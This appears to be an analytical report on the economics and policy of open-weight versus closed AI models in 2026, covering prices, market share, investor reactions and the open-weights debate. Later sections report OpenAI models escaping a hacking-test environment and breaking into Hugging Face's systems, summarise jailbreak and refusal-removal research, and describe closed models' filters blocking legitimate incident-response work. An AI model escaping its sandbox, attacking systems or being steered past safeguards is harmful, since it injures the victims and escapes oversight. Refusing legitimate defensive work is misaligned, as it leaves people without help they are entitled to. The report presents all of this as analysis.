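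Some prices may be too low to last. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) argues that the lowest prices on the market are below the cost of serving the models and that private lenders are paying the difference. DeepSeek's margin suggests this isn't true of every cheap model.

To compare prices, suppose a company's agents read 50 million tokens in a month and write 5 million. In July 2026 Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the bill would be 50 × $10 + 5 × $50 = $750. The table shows what the same usage would cost with other models, using the prices that Taboga collected. Its last column gives the total cost of running each model on all the tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

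| Model | Weights | Input, per million | Output, per million | Monthly bill | Cost of the index tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $750 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $400 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $375 | $3,753 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $225 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $130 | $640 |
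| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $92 | $712 |

These bills are based on every model using the same number of tokens for the same work, but Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens during the index tests, roughly twice the median of 63 million. If K3 wrote 10 million tokens to do the company's work, its bill would rise from $225 to $300. An agent's harness also sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step, so a model that writes more also receives more input. If K3's input doubled too, its bill would be $450, or 60% of Fable 5's bill instead of 30%.

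In the actual tests, K3 cost 43% as much as Fable 5, between these two figures, and was less than half as fast. GLM-5.2's monthly bill was 12% of Fable 5's and its test cost was 13%, so it kept nearly all of its price advantage. The cheapest model to test was Grok 4.5, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, so a developer that charges high prices can be undercut by closed competitors as well as open ones.

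### Whether customers switch

Most customers didn't switch to open models in 2025. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September and earned 96% of the revenue. Open models cost far less and scored about 90% as well as closed models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

In Nagle and Yue's study, closed models cost about six or eight times as much as open ones, depending on how prices are averaged. On the weekly measure, open models cost 15.66% as much as closed ones, which makes closed models about 6.4 times as expensive. Averaged over the whole summer's usage, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23, a ratio of about 8.1. Nagle and Yue use the sixfold figure in their abstract, and Taboga repeats it next to the two dollar prices.

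Some customers even paid more for a model with lower scores. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA and on a coding test at about a tenth of the price, but customers used GPT-4.1 far more. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving to cheaper open models with better scores. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from one marketplace and assumes that only price and test scores matter, although paying extra for reliability isn't necessarily a waste. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that they can't tell whether habit, trust, the effort of switching or a lack of information explains the choices.

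By the summer of 2026, the situation on OpenRouter had changed completely. Taboga tracked the closed models of the four leading US developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models of the top four | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

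The four companies lost most of their share while their usage grew almost fortyfold. Their share had hardly moved a year after DeepSeek R1 appeared at the start of the period. Nearly all of the loss came in the last six months, when their usage almost tripled and everyone else's grew more than fifteenfold. "Everyone else" includes some closed models from smaller companies, so the open share was somewhat below 77%.

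OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue put it at just under 1% of paid model use in 2025. Its customers chose a service designed to make switching easy, so they are probably more willing than most to try open models. The data leave out ChatGPT subscriptions and companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. They also leave out people who run open models on their own machines, which biases the figures against open models.

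Token counts are also a poor measure of spending. At Vercel, another platform that routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August 2026, up from 13% in April. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there, TechCentral.ie reported.

The best data on business spending come from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for more than 70,000 US businesses. Ramp counts how many of them pay a model-serving platform, as a proxy for using open or Chinese models. The share of AI-buying businesses that did so rose from 4.5% in January 2026 to 5.8% in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and reached 6.4% in August. These platform customers were unusually heavy users of AI, spending a median of $248 per employee in June, compared with $10.59 for all AI-buying businesses. That month, 96.4% of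 the platform customers also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

Ramp thinks the measure overstates open use because many of the platforms also sell access to closed models. But the measure would also miss a company that runs a downloaded model on ordinary rented servers.

A business can keep paying Anthropic and still move a lot of work elsewhere. For example, Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that coding costs at Revolut, a British financial company, fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. Nebius' *Revolut on the Inference Frontier* describes a smaller saving elsewhere in the company, where agents that investigate financial crime moved to Kimi K2.5 at about a third of the cost. Nebius sells the service that Revolut moved to, so its account is partly an advertisement. Neither source reports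 whether the engineers got as much done as before, and a 90% saving is worth much less if they didn't.

Customers can save money without leaving a closed developer, because most of these companies also sell cheaper models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that usage growth in August came mainly from mid-priced models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. Some businesses had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. Fable 5, Anthropic's most expensive model, made up only 6% of the Anthropic tokens businesses bought, according to Nolan. Much of the switching away from the best closed models has therefore been to other closed models.

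### What investors made of R1 and K3

Share prices suggest which companies investors expected to suffer. Taboga compared the stock market falls around two Chinese releases, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. The overall falls were almost the same size, but different companies lost the most.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
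| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed in the comparison | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not listed in the comparison | −35.1% |

R1 alarmed investors mainly because it seemed cheap to make and run. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, while an outside estimate for GPT-4 was $79 million. R1's output cost $2.19 per million tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Investors feared that if good AI needed so little computing, the world might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between spring 2025 and spring 2026, because people used far more AI as it became cheaper.

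Kimi K3 wasn't especially cheap, so Taboga thinks investors were reacting to the arrival of another capable supplier at existing prices. The shares that fell most were those of Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which, like Moonshot, had little to sell besides their models. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they have large businesses in areas such as shopping, games and phones, and their shares hardly fell. Contracts that track the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, which weren't yet publicly listed, fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. These contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, often in small volumes, so their prices are less reliable than share prices.

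Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused the falls. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip makers and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The choice of dates is also partly a matter of judgement. The contrast between Zhipu and Alibaba is more informative than the overall falls, because the fighting and the chip news affected both companies. However, shares in a young, specialised company like Zhipu tend to swing more anyway.

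The July figures are also a weak test of how free models affect competitors, because Moonshot didn't publish K3's weights until ten days after the period in the table ended. Investors knew the weights would be free to download, but nobody could host a copy yet. The companies that seemed to suffer most also published open-weight models, so an open release may hurt other open developers before it hurts OpenAI.

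### Whether developers still recover their costs

The leading closed developers kept growing as open models spread. Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures that Willison cites. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that the company's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November.

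Growth has slowed at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 145% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but only by about 45% from the second to the third. OpenAI's annualised revenue hardly changed in the two months to the end of November. Ramp's data don't support blaming open models for the slowdown. Spending on tokens was flat in August and September, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributes this mainly to falling prices for the best models and to improvements in cheaper ones. A month earlier, Ramp had written that adoption of open or Chinese models did not seem to be driving these trends. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic's growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter.

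Open models could still hurt closed developers indirectly by pushing down prices. A closed developer that cuts its prices to keep its customers loses revenue even if none of them leave, and a count of who uses open models would not show this. Nagle and Yue think that cheap open models probably limit what closed developers can charge. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September 2026, and OpenAI cut the price of one of its main models by 80% in July. But closed developers also compete with each other. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, expects more pressure on prices from SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, whose share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. None of these sources separates the effect of open models from that of closed rivals.

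Lower prices don't reduce revenue if sellers make up for them by selling more tokens. The average price paid by Ramp's business customers fell by 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents per million tokens, according to Fortune (2026). Sellers would have needed to sell about 69% more tokens to earn the same amount (1 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1.69). In the latest month of data, the price fell by another 21% and total AI spending still rose by 1.65%, so usage grew just fast enough to offset the lower price. An analyst at the investment research company Morningstar told TechCentral.ie that even a 90% price cut wouldn't reduce total spending if usage kept growing at its current pace. Usage would have to grow tenfold to offset a cut that large.

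A developer also has some time before a free model catches up. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, and open models lagged by about four months on average. Anthropic therefore seems to earn most of its money from a model while it is still ahead or only just matched, and then has to release a better one. Free alternatives make the next release more urgent, but they don't prevent a company from making money before then.

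This depends on usage continuing to grow and on each new model being clearly better. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, and it has to pay whether or not customers stay. It also depends on a small group of customers. Roughly 1% of businesses provide about 80% of the business revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and these are mostly technology and finance companies backed by venture capital. They have more engineers than most customers, so they could probably switch more easily. If they switched, the fourth premise could become true quite quickly.

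Developers of open models have the same problem, because giving away a model doesn't reduce the cost of training the next one. DeepSeek earned 475 million yuan (about $71 million) in the first seven months of 2026 but had a net loss of 715 million yuan, despite its high margin on API sales.

### How the companies have responded

Anthropic and OpenAI reacted in opposite ways to OpenClaw. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting people run it on a Claude subscription because of the cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend*. A company can offer a flat monthly price because most subscribers type a few questions a day, and light users pay for heavy ones. An agent that runs around the clock can call the model thousands of times a day.

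On 2 May OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that people could use their ChatGPT subscriptions with OpenClaw. For $20 a month, plus $3 for an optional service that hosts the agent, a subscriber could run it on GPT-5.4 without paying per token. The monthly workload in the earlier example would cost $400 at the list price of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI spends less than that to serve it, but could easily lose money on a subscriber who used that much. The offer makes sense if it attracts many new subscribers and most of them use much less. OpenClaw had about 3.2 million users at the time, and OpenAI had already hired its creator and promised support for the foundation that would run the project.

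The dispute complicates the undercutting argument, because a free harness competes with paid assistants but also gives people a reason to pay for more use of the model that runs it. OpenAI treated OpenClaw as a way to find customers, while Anthropic treated the same customers as too expensive to serve at a flat price. Other companies sell their own versions of the free software. Nvidia's NemoClaw adds security features for businesses, and Tencent built ClawPro for the Chinese market.

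Closed developers have also published free models. OpenAI has gpt-oss and Google has Gemma, both much smaller than the companies' main models, and Nvidia publishes a family called Nemotron. Taboga compares this to the aftermath of free software's spread in the 1990s. Microsoft was openly hostile to the free operating system Linux but later sold it as part of its cloud service, and Oracle, which sells database software, bought the developer of MySQL, a popular free database. A company that controls something customers can't easily get elsewhere can gain when the products used with it become cheap. Nvidia is the clearest case, because it sells chips, which free models need to run.

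The comparison with free software is imperfect, as Taboga notes. Volunteers wrote much of the early free software, while today's open models come from companies that spend a lot on training and publish for strategic reasons. Those companies can stop publishing or add restrictions, as Meta did when it stopped releasing its best models openly in April 2026 and Moonshot did when it tightened its licence.

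Developers can also sell products that rely on more than the model. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI made its personal agents, called Dots, available to people who pay $20 a month. They browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). OpenClaw can do much of this for free, but the user has to set it up and keep it secure. Meta's competing agent, Muse, gained more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada in about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is about three times the number The Next Web gave for OpenClaw in May. The dates and definitions differ, but a popular free agent hasn't stopped large companies from finding users for their own.

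Whether those users stay is harder to predict. Taboga expects the effort of moving conversations, settings and permissions to keep many of them from switching. Business customers seem freer to leave. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* called the cost of switching between Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding models minimal, and businesses later told Ramp that their contracts with the two companies did little to stop them from leaving. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

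### When openness pays

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines when a developer should share its technology even though rivals will benefit. It uses a mathematical model with three companies and two periods. An established developer sells access to an AI model, and a second company, the "deployer", adapts it into a product for the public. In the second period, a rival developer arrives with a competing AI model, and the deployer chooses between the two.

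The established developer first chooses a fee and a level of openness, which can range from good documentation to downloadable weights. More openness makes the developer's model easier to adapt, so the deployer invests more and uses the model more. But some of what the developer publishes, such as tools and settings, also makes the rival's model easier to adapt later. Meanwhile, the deployer learns from experience how to get good results from the first model, which gives it a reason to stay.

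The developer's best strategy depends on how much that experience is worth:

| Value of experience with one model | Fee | Openness | What happens when the rival arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ("Harvest") | High | Full | The deployer leaves, after the developer has earned what it could |
| Medium ("Defend") | High | Restricted | The deployer stays, because the rival's model is hard to adapt |
| High ("Dominate") | Low | Partial, but greater than in "Defend" | The deployer stays, because it has learned so much about the first model |

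Openness is highest when the developer expects to lose the customer anyway. It drops when keeping the customer becomes worthwhile, then rises again as experience plays a larger part in keeping the customer.

The model also implies that a law requiring full openness can leave society worse off. A developer in the "Dominate" position charges little at first because it expects to earn the money back later. If a law forces it to publish everything, the rival's model may become so easy to adapt that the deployer will switch whatever the developer does. The developer then has no reason to keep its early price low and raises it. The deployer may therefore invest less, even though the developer's AI model is more open. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss to society is greater than the later gain from easier switching.

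The paper shows that this result is possible under its assumptions, but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in practice. The trap can disappear if what the deployer learns about one model is also useful with another. Ramp's reports of easy switching suggest that this is often true for coding. It may be less true for a product such as Harvey Tenet, because Harvey has trained Kimi K3 itself on legal work and would have to repeat that training on any new model.

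OpenAI's offer to OpenClaw users looks a little like the "Dominate" strategy of charging a low price now in the hope of keeping customers later. Meta's changes of direction are harder to fit into the model. Xu and colleagues cite Meta's move from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark as a reason to treat openness as a business decision, but they don't test their theory on it. The company also earns most of its money from advertising, and the model doesn't account for a developer that can afford to give its AI away because it sells something else.

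## The case for open release

The best-known argument for publishing weights is an open letter dated 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). The original version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Mozilla and Palantir. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter, which was clearly meant to discourage the US government from banning or limiting open-weight models. Moonshot had unveiled Kimi K3 eight days before the letter, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

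Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Most of the signatories would gain from more open models, because they sell chips, cloud computing or software built on other companies' models. That's a reason to check their arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong. Google and OpenAI earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, so their signatures are more surprising. But they gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

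The signatories argue against banning open weights, a much weaker position than arguing that every model should be published. They admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Amodei also opposes a ban and agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for some uses. He and the signatories disagree mainly about whether openness makes models safer and whether giving everyone powerful AI helps defenders more than attackers.

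### Wider access

Konwinski (2026) writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that training a leading model costs billions of dollars. Hardly any hospital, school or small company could afford that. If a developer publishes the weights, these organizations can use and adapt the model for roughly the cost of the computing. This argument holds only if they can get that computing and someone keeps publishing good models.

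The price differences and the examples of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, described earlier, support the argument that open release benefits businesses with engineers. Users also have more models to choose from. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that the number of open-weight models, and of organisations making them, has grown faster since 2023 than for closed models.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) argues that limited access to computing power restricts who can take part even when the models are open. Few organisations can run Kimi K3 themselves, but many could run a smaller model. Commenting on Hugging Face's account of a break-in that summer, one reader asked whether an organisation without expensive servers could analyse such an attack with a 27-billion-parameter model. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four "sparks", apparently Nvidia's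 small desktop AI computers. If so, a small company could afford to run a strong model, though few households could.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi supports open models but thinks the debate sometimes ignores money. Volunteers can't contribute a billion dollars' worth of chips, so access to better models depends on companies or governments continuing to pay for training and give away the results.

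### Control over data and continuity

A company that uses a closed model has to send its data to someone else's computers, and the provider may keep it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began storing customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy has "real costs" with customers. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own computers avoids this problem. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites the US government, which can run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on classified systems with no outside connection and no usage policy to negotiate.

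The privacy argument is fairly weak for the many users who rent an open model from a host. They can choose a host they trust, but customers of closed models can also negotiate over how long a provider keeps their data.

One argument for open release is continuity of access, because nobody can remotely withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Customers can lose a closed model quickly. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

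Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. Customers could use Fable 5 again the next day.

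The government issued the order because researchers at Amazon had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it's right, the government cut off a closed model over something that people could do with a free one.

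The order did not stop all work with Claude, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A customer could also protect itself by keeping accounts with two closed providers, but this helps a foreign company less, since one government could restrict both at once. Supporters of open models express this worry with the slogan "not your weights, not your brain", quoted in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*.

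Open weights don't fully solve the problem either. Under the ban on Chinese models that officials were considering in July, a law-abiding company would have lost its open model too. A downloaded model doesn't improve unless somebody trains it further. The user keeps a working tool, which is valuable in an emergency, but may be well behind competitors a year later.

### Independent research

Outsiders can learn a lot about a closed model by asking it questions, but some experiments require its weights. A researcher may want to see which internal numbers change when the model refuses a request, or calculate how a small change in the prompt affects the probability of each possible reply. The signatories argue that publishing weights lets many more people do such work, find faults and develop safeguards.

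Open models have already made important safety findings possible. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of small open models to calculate which characters, added to the end of a harmful request, would make a model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The resulting strings, which looked like nonsense, also worked on closed commercial models such as ChatGPT.

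In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open models and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. Removing the pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Researchers learned from this how shallow the safety training was, but anyone with the weights could use the same method to undo that training with little computing power.

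Controlled access has been enough for some discoveries. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o, a closed model, to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, including the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found this effect without having GPT-4o's weights, though they could not look inside the model to see what had changed.

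A developer could also let vetted researchers run the experiments of Zou or Arditi on its own machines. But the developer decides who gets in and what they may do, and it may not welcome a study that embarrasses it. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved, and they planned to publish the terms of their work. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted one of the models, an internal prototype, and closed it to research, which was probably sensible for safety but means that a sceptic can't simply repeat the tests.

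One advantage of controlled access over downloaded weights is that it can include the filters and monitoring around a commercial model. Anthropic says that government testers, outside organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards before release. Outsiders could not have tested most of those safeguards with the weights alone.

A lack of computing power also limits independent research. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that if the public has open weights but no public computing, only the owners of the chips can audit the models. Konwinski writes that the universities behind many early breakthroughs have almost no access to computing on the scale the leading companies use. Research on small models requires much less computing power, and Zou's team needed only small ones.

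The research argument does little to justify releasing the most capable models. Researchers made these discoveries with models well behind the best of their time, and could have made them even if the leading developers had published only older or smaller ones. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models, and open weights would help more people study it. But those models could also do the most damage if misused, so controlled access seems the better first step for them. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

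### Hugging Face's investigation

Attackers already use advanced AI, so the signatories argue that defenders need models of comparable ability and can't rely on closed ones, whose safeguards may block legitimate work. Hugging Face had a similar experience in July 2026, shortly before the letter appeared, when OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from the test environment and broke into part of the company's systems.

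The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face wanted AI agents to work out the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. It first sent the material to closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

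The team switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model from China's Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company. To stop the attack, staff also had to close the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, as in any other break-in.

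The refusals happened partly because Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter it added to end the June suspension also made false alarms more common in ordinary coding. Hugging Face's investigators encountered Anthropic's safeguards about two weeks later.

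People drew different conclusions from the case. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the guardrails had "impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said they let the team work without asking anyone's permission. In its own report, the company was more cautious and said the incident was not an argument against safety measures on closed models.

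Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors, but points out that banning them would have left Hugging Face with only the American models it had already tried. Another American or European open model might have worked, so the incident is better evidence for having some capable open model than for having a Chinese one.

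### Whether vetted access would have been enough

Closed developers can instead relax safeguards for security professionals whose identity and work they have checked. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes one such programme as of July 2026, under which the company aimed to decide on applications within two business days, required approved users to let it retain their data, and warned that its safeguards might still block their legitimate work. OpenAI had a similar programme but admitted Hugging Face only after the incident.

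The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. An application made after the break-in would have taken most of that time. Approval in advance would have helped much more, and it is more useful now that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has a "Defense Access" tier that explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis. The table compares this tier with the July programme and with what Hugging Face did.

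| | Anthropic's programme, July 2026 | Defense Access, since October 2026 | GLM-5.2 on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Aim of two business days | Target of two days, with identity checks | None needed |
| Models | Opus and Sonnet | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet | GLM-5.2 |
| Attack data | Anthropic retains it | Anthropic retains it, with some exemptions | Stays with the user |
| Filters may block legitimate work | Yes | Yes, though Anthropic aims to reduce this | No provider's filter |
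| Who can withdraw access | Anthropic, or a government acting through it | The same | Nobody from a distance |

A company that joined today and prepared properly could probably do most of what Hugging Face needed with a closed model, and might get better answers. It would still have to share sensitive data in most cases, and it could lose access just when it needed the model. The June order cut off everyone using Mythos 5, including vetted partners, and the government began restoring access for some American organisations only after two weeks. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

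Selective access also makes AI companies partly responsible for deciding who counts as a defender, as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* noted in June. In July the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, estimated that almost all defenders were outside selective-access programmes. Its former head of research, Rob T. Lee, wrote in another SANS post that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". A report on the incident, which Lee helped write, reached the same conclusion.

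Open models and commercial assistants work well together. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* teaches digital forensics with local models but advises investigators to use commercial tools when they suit the job better. The case for keeping an open model as a backup seems strong. But a backup only has to be good enough to read the logs, so the need for one doesn't mean developers should publish every new model as soon as it is ready.

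### Attackers and defenders

Hugging Face's experience is evidence that open models can help defenders, but attackers can download the same models. The signatories' argument holds only if defenders gain more than attackers. This is plausible in software, because the owner of a program can search it for flaws before anyone attacks it, and one correction can protect every customer who installs it. After OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool that stores software packages, its maker fixed the flaw within weeks.

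Attackers also have advantages, because they need only one way in and an AI agent loses very little when an attempt fails. Most of the roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed, but the attack still succeeded. Defenders also have to install each fix, which takes some hospitals and local governments months. Wide access may therefore help well-staffed companies while making organisations with few technicians easier targets.

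It also matters who gets a model first. Suppose attackers need *A* days to turn a new model into a working attack, defenders need *D* days to find and fix the flaw, and defenders receive the model *h* days early. People are exposed for

*D* − *A* − *h* days

or not at all if the result is zero or less. With made-up figures of 30 days for the fix and 10 for the attack, people are exposed for 20 days if everyone gets the model at once. A two-week head start reduces that to 6 days. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 makes sense for this reason, and so do programmes that give defenders early access to closed models. Open release may be better than leaving defenders with nothing, but it isn't necessarily better than giving it to them first.

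The same head start would make almost no difference if the defence took years. Amodei fears this is true of biology. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take several years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. If the attack takes 60 days to prepare and the defence takes two years, people are exposed for 670 days without a head start and 656 days with a two-week one.

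Amodei may be a little pessimistic about vaccines. US regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. But manufacturing enough doses and vaccinating most people took much longer, and AI can't quickly supply the factories and nurses needed for that. Some defences, such as better ventilation and stocks of good masks, work against many pathogens without a new vaccine for each. But governments would have to pay for them before an attack, and broad access to AI doesn't ensure that they will.

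Amodei's claim about the attacker is less certain. A person who wants to make a biological weapon needs laboratory skill and equipment as well as instructions, and Amodei's argument depends on future models making up for much of what that person lacks. Even so, vaccinating a country is so different from installing a software update that evidence from one field doesn't transfer to the other. The signatories discuss attackers and defenders only in cybersecurity and don't mention biology. Their claim that broad access favours defenders is plausible for many kinds of software, but they give no reason to believe it for pathogens.

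### Concentration of power

The signatories also argue that letting a few companies control the best AI is risky, because each company becomes a single point of failure and its customers have little power to object. Konwinski argues that democracy depends on distrust of concentrated power, and that a company's good intentions are no substitute for limits on what it can do. If people own their models, neither a company nor a government can so easily dictate how they use them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open weights as the only way an AI can truly be the user's property.

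Open weights spread one kind of power by letting anyone who downloads a model use it and change it against its developer's wishes. The developer also can't later raise the price of that copy. Open models give customers of closed companies an alternative, and many customers on one marketplace have already switched.

The power to make new models remains with the organisations that have the chips, data and money. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a developer who publishes weights, but keeps its training data secret and uses computing power nobody else has, gives others the model but not the ability to produce or challenge it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) also finds hierarchies among open models, based on computing, data and expertise. Atkinson goes further in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), arguing that open generative AI has not really disrupted the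 established oligopolies. That argument seemed more convincing in 2025, when closed models still handled most of the traffic, than it does now.

Equal access to a model's weights does little to reduce the advantage of having more computing power. A company with eight suitable chips might run a few dozen agents at a time, while one with 100,000 chips could run several hundred thousand. If the work divides easily, as searching code for flaws often does, the larger company can do in an hour what would take the smaller one more than a year.

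The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing for startups and researchers. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* argues that this would not be enough without open weights. If the public owns computing but can use it only for closed models, the organisation that allocates access becomes the new gatekeeper.

Some people worry that open models would eventually concentrate power in governments. BuzzMachine's *AI Communism* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's director of strategic futures, as warning that a world dominated by open weights will probably end with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. This could happen if free models left only governments able to pay for training. But the evidence that free models are doing this is weak so far, and Ball's employer would lose if they did. A country could also fund public models without forbidding private ones, just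 as many countries have both public and private universities.

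## What a developer gives up by publishing weights

After release, the developer of a closed model can correct many mistakes that the developer of an open-weight model mostly can't. Any protection for an open-weight model therefore has to be built into the weights before they go online. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, with mixed results.

### Why a release can't be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back from people who have copied them. Deleting the official download makes the model harder to find, but copies remain on other sites and on private machines.

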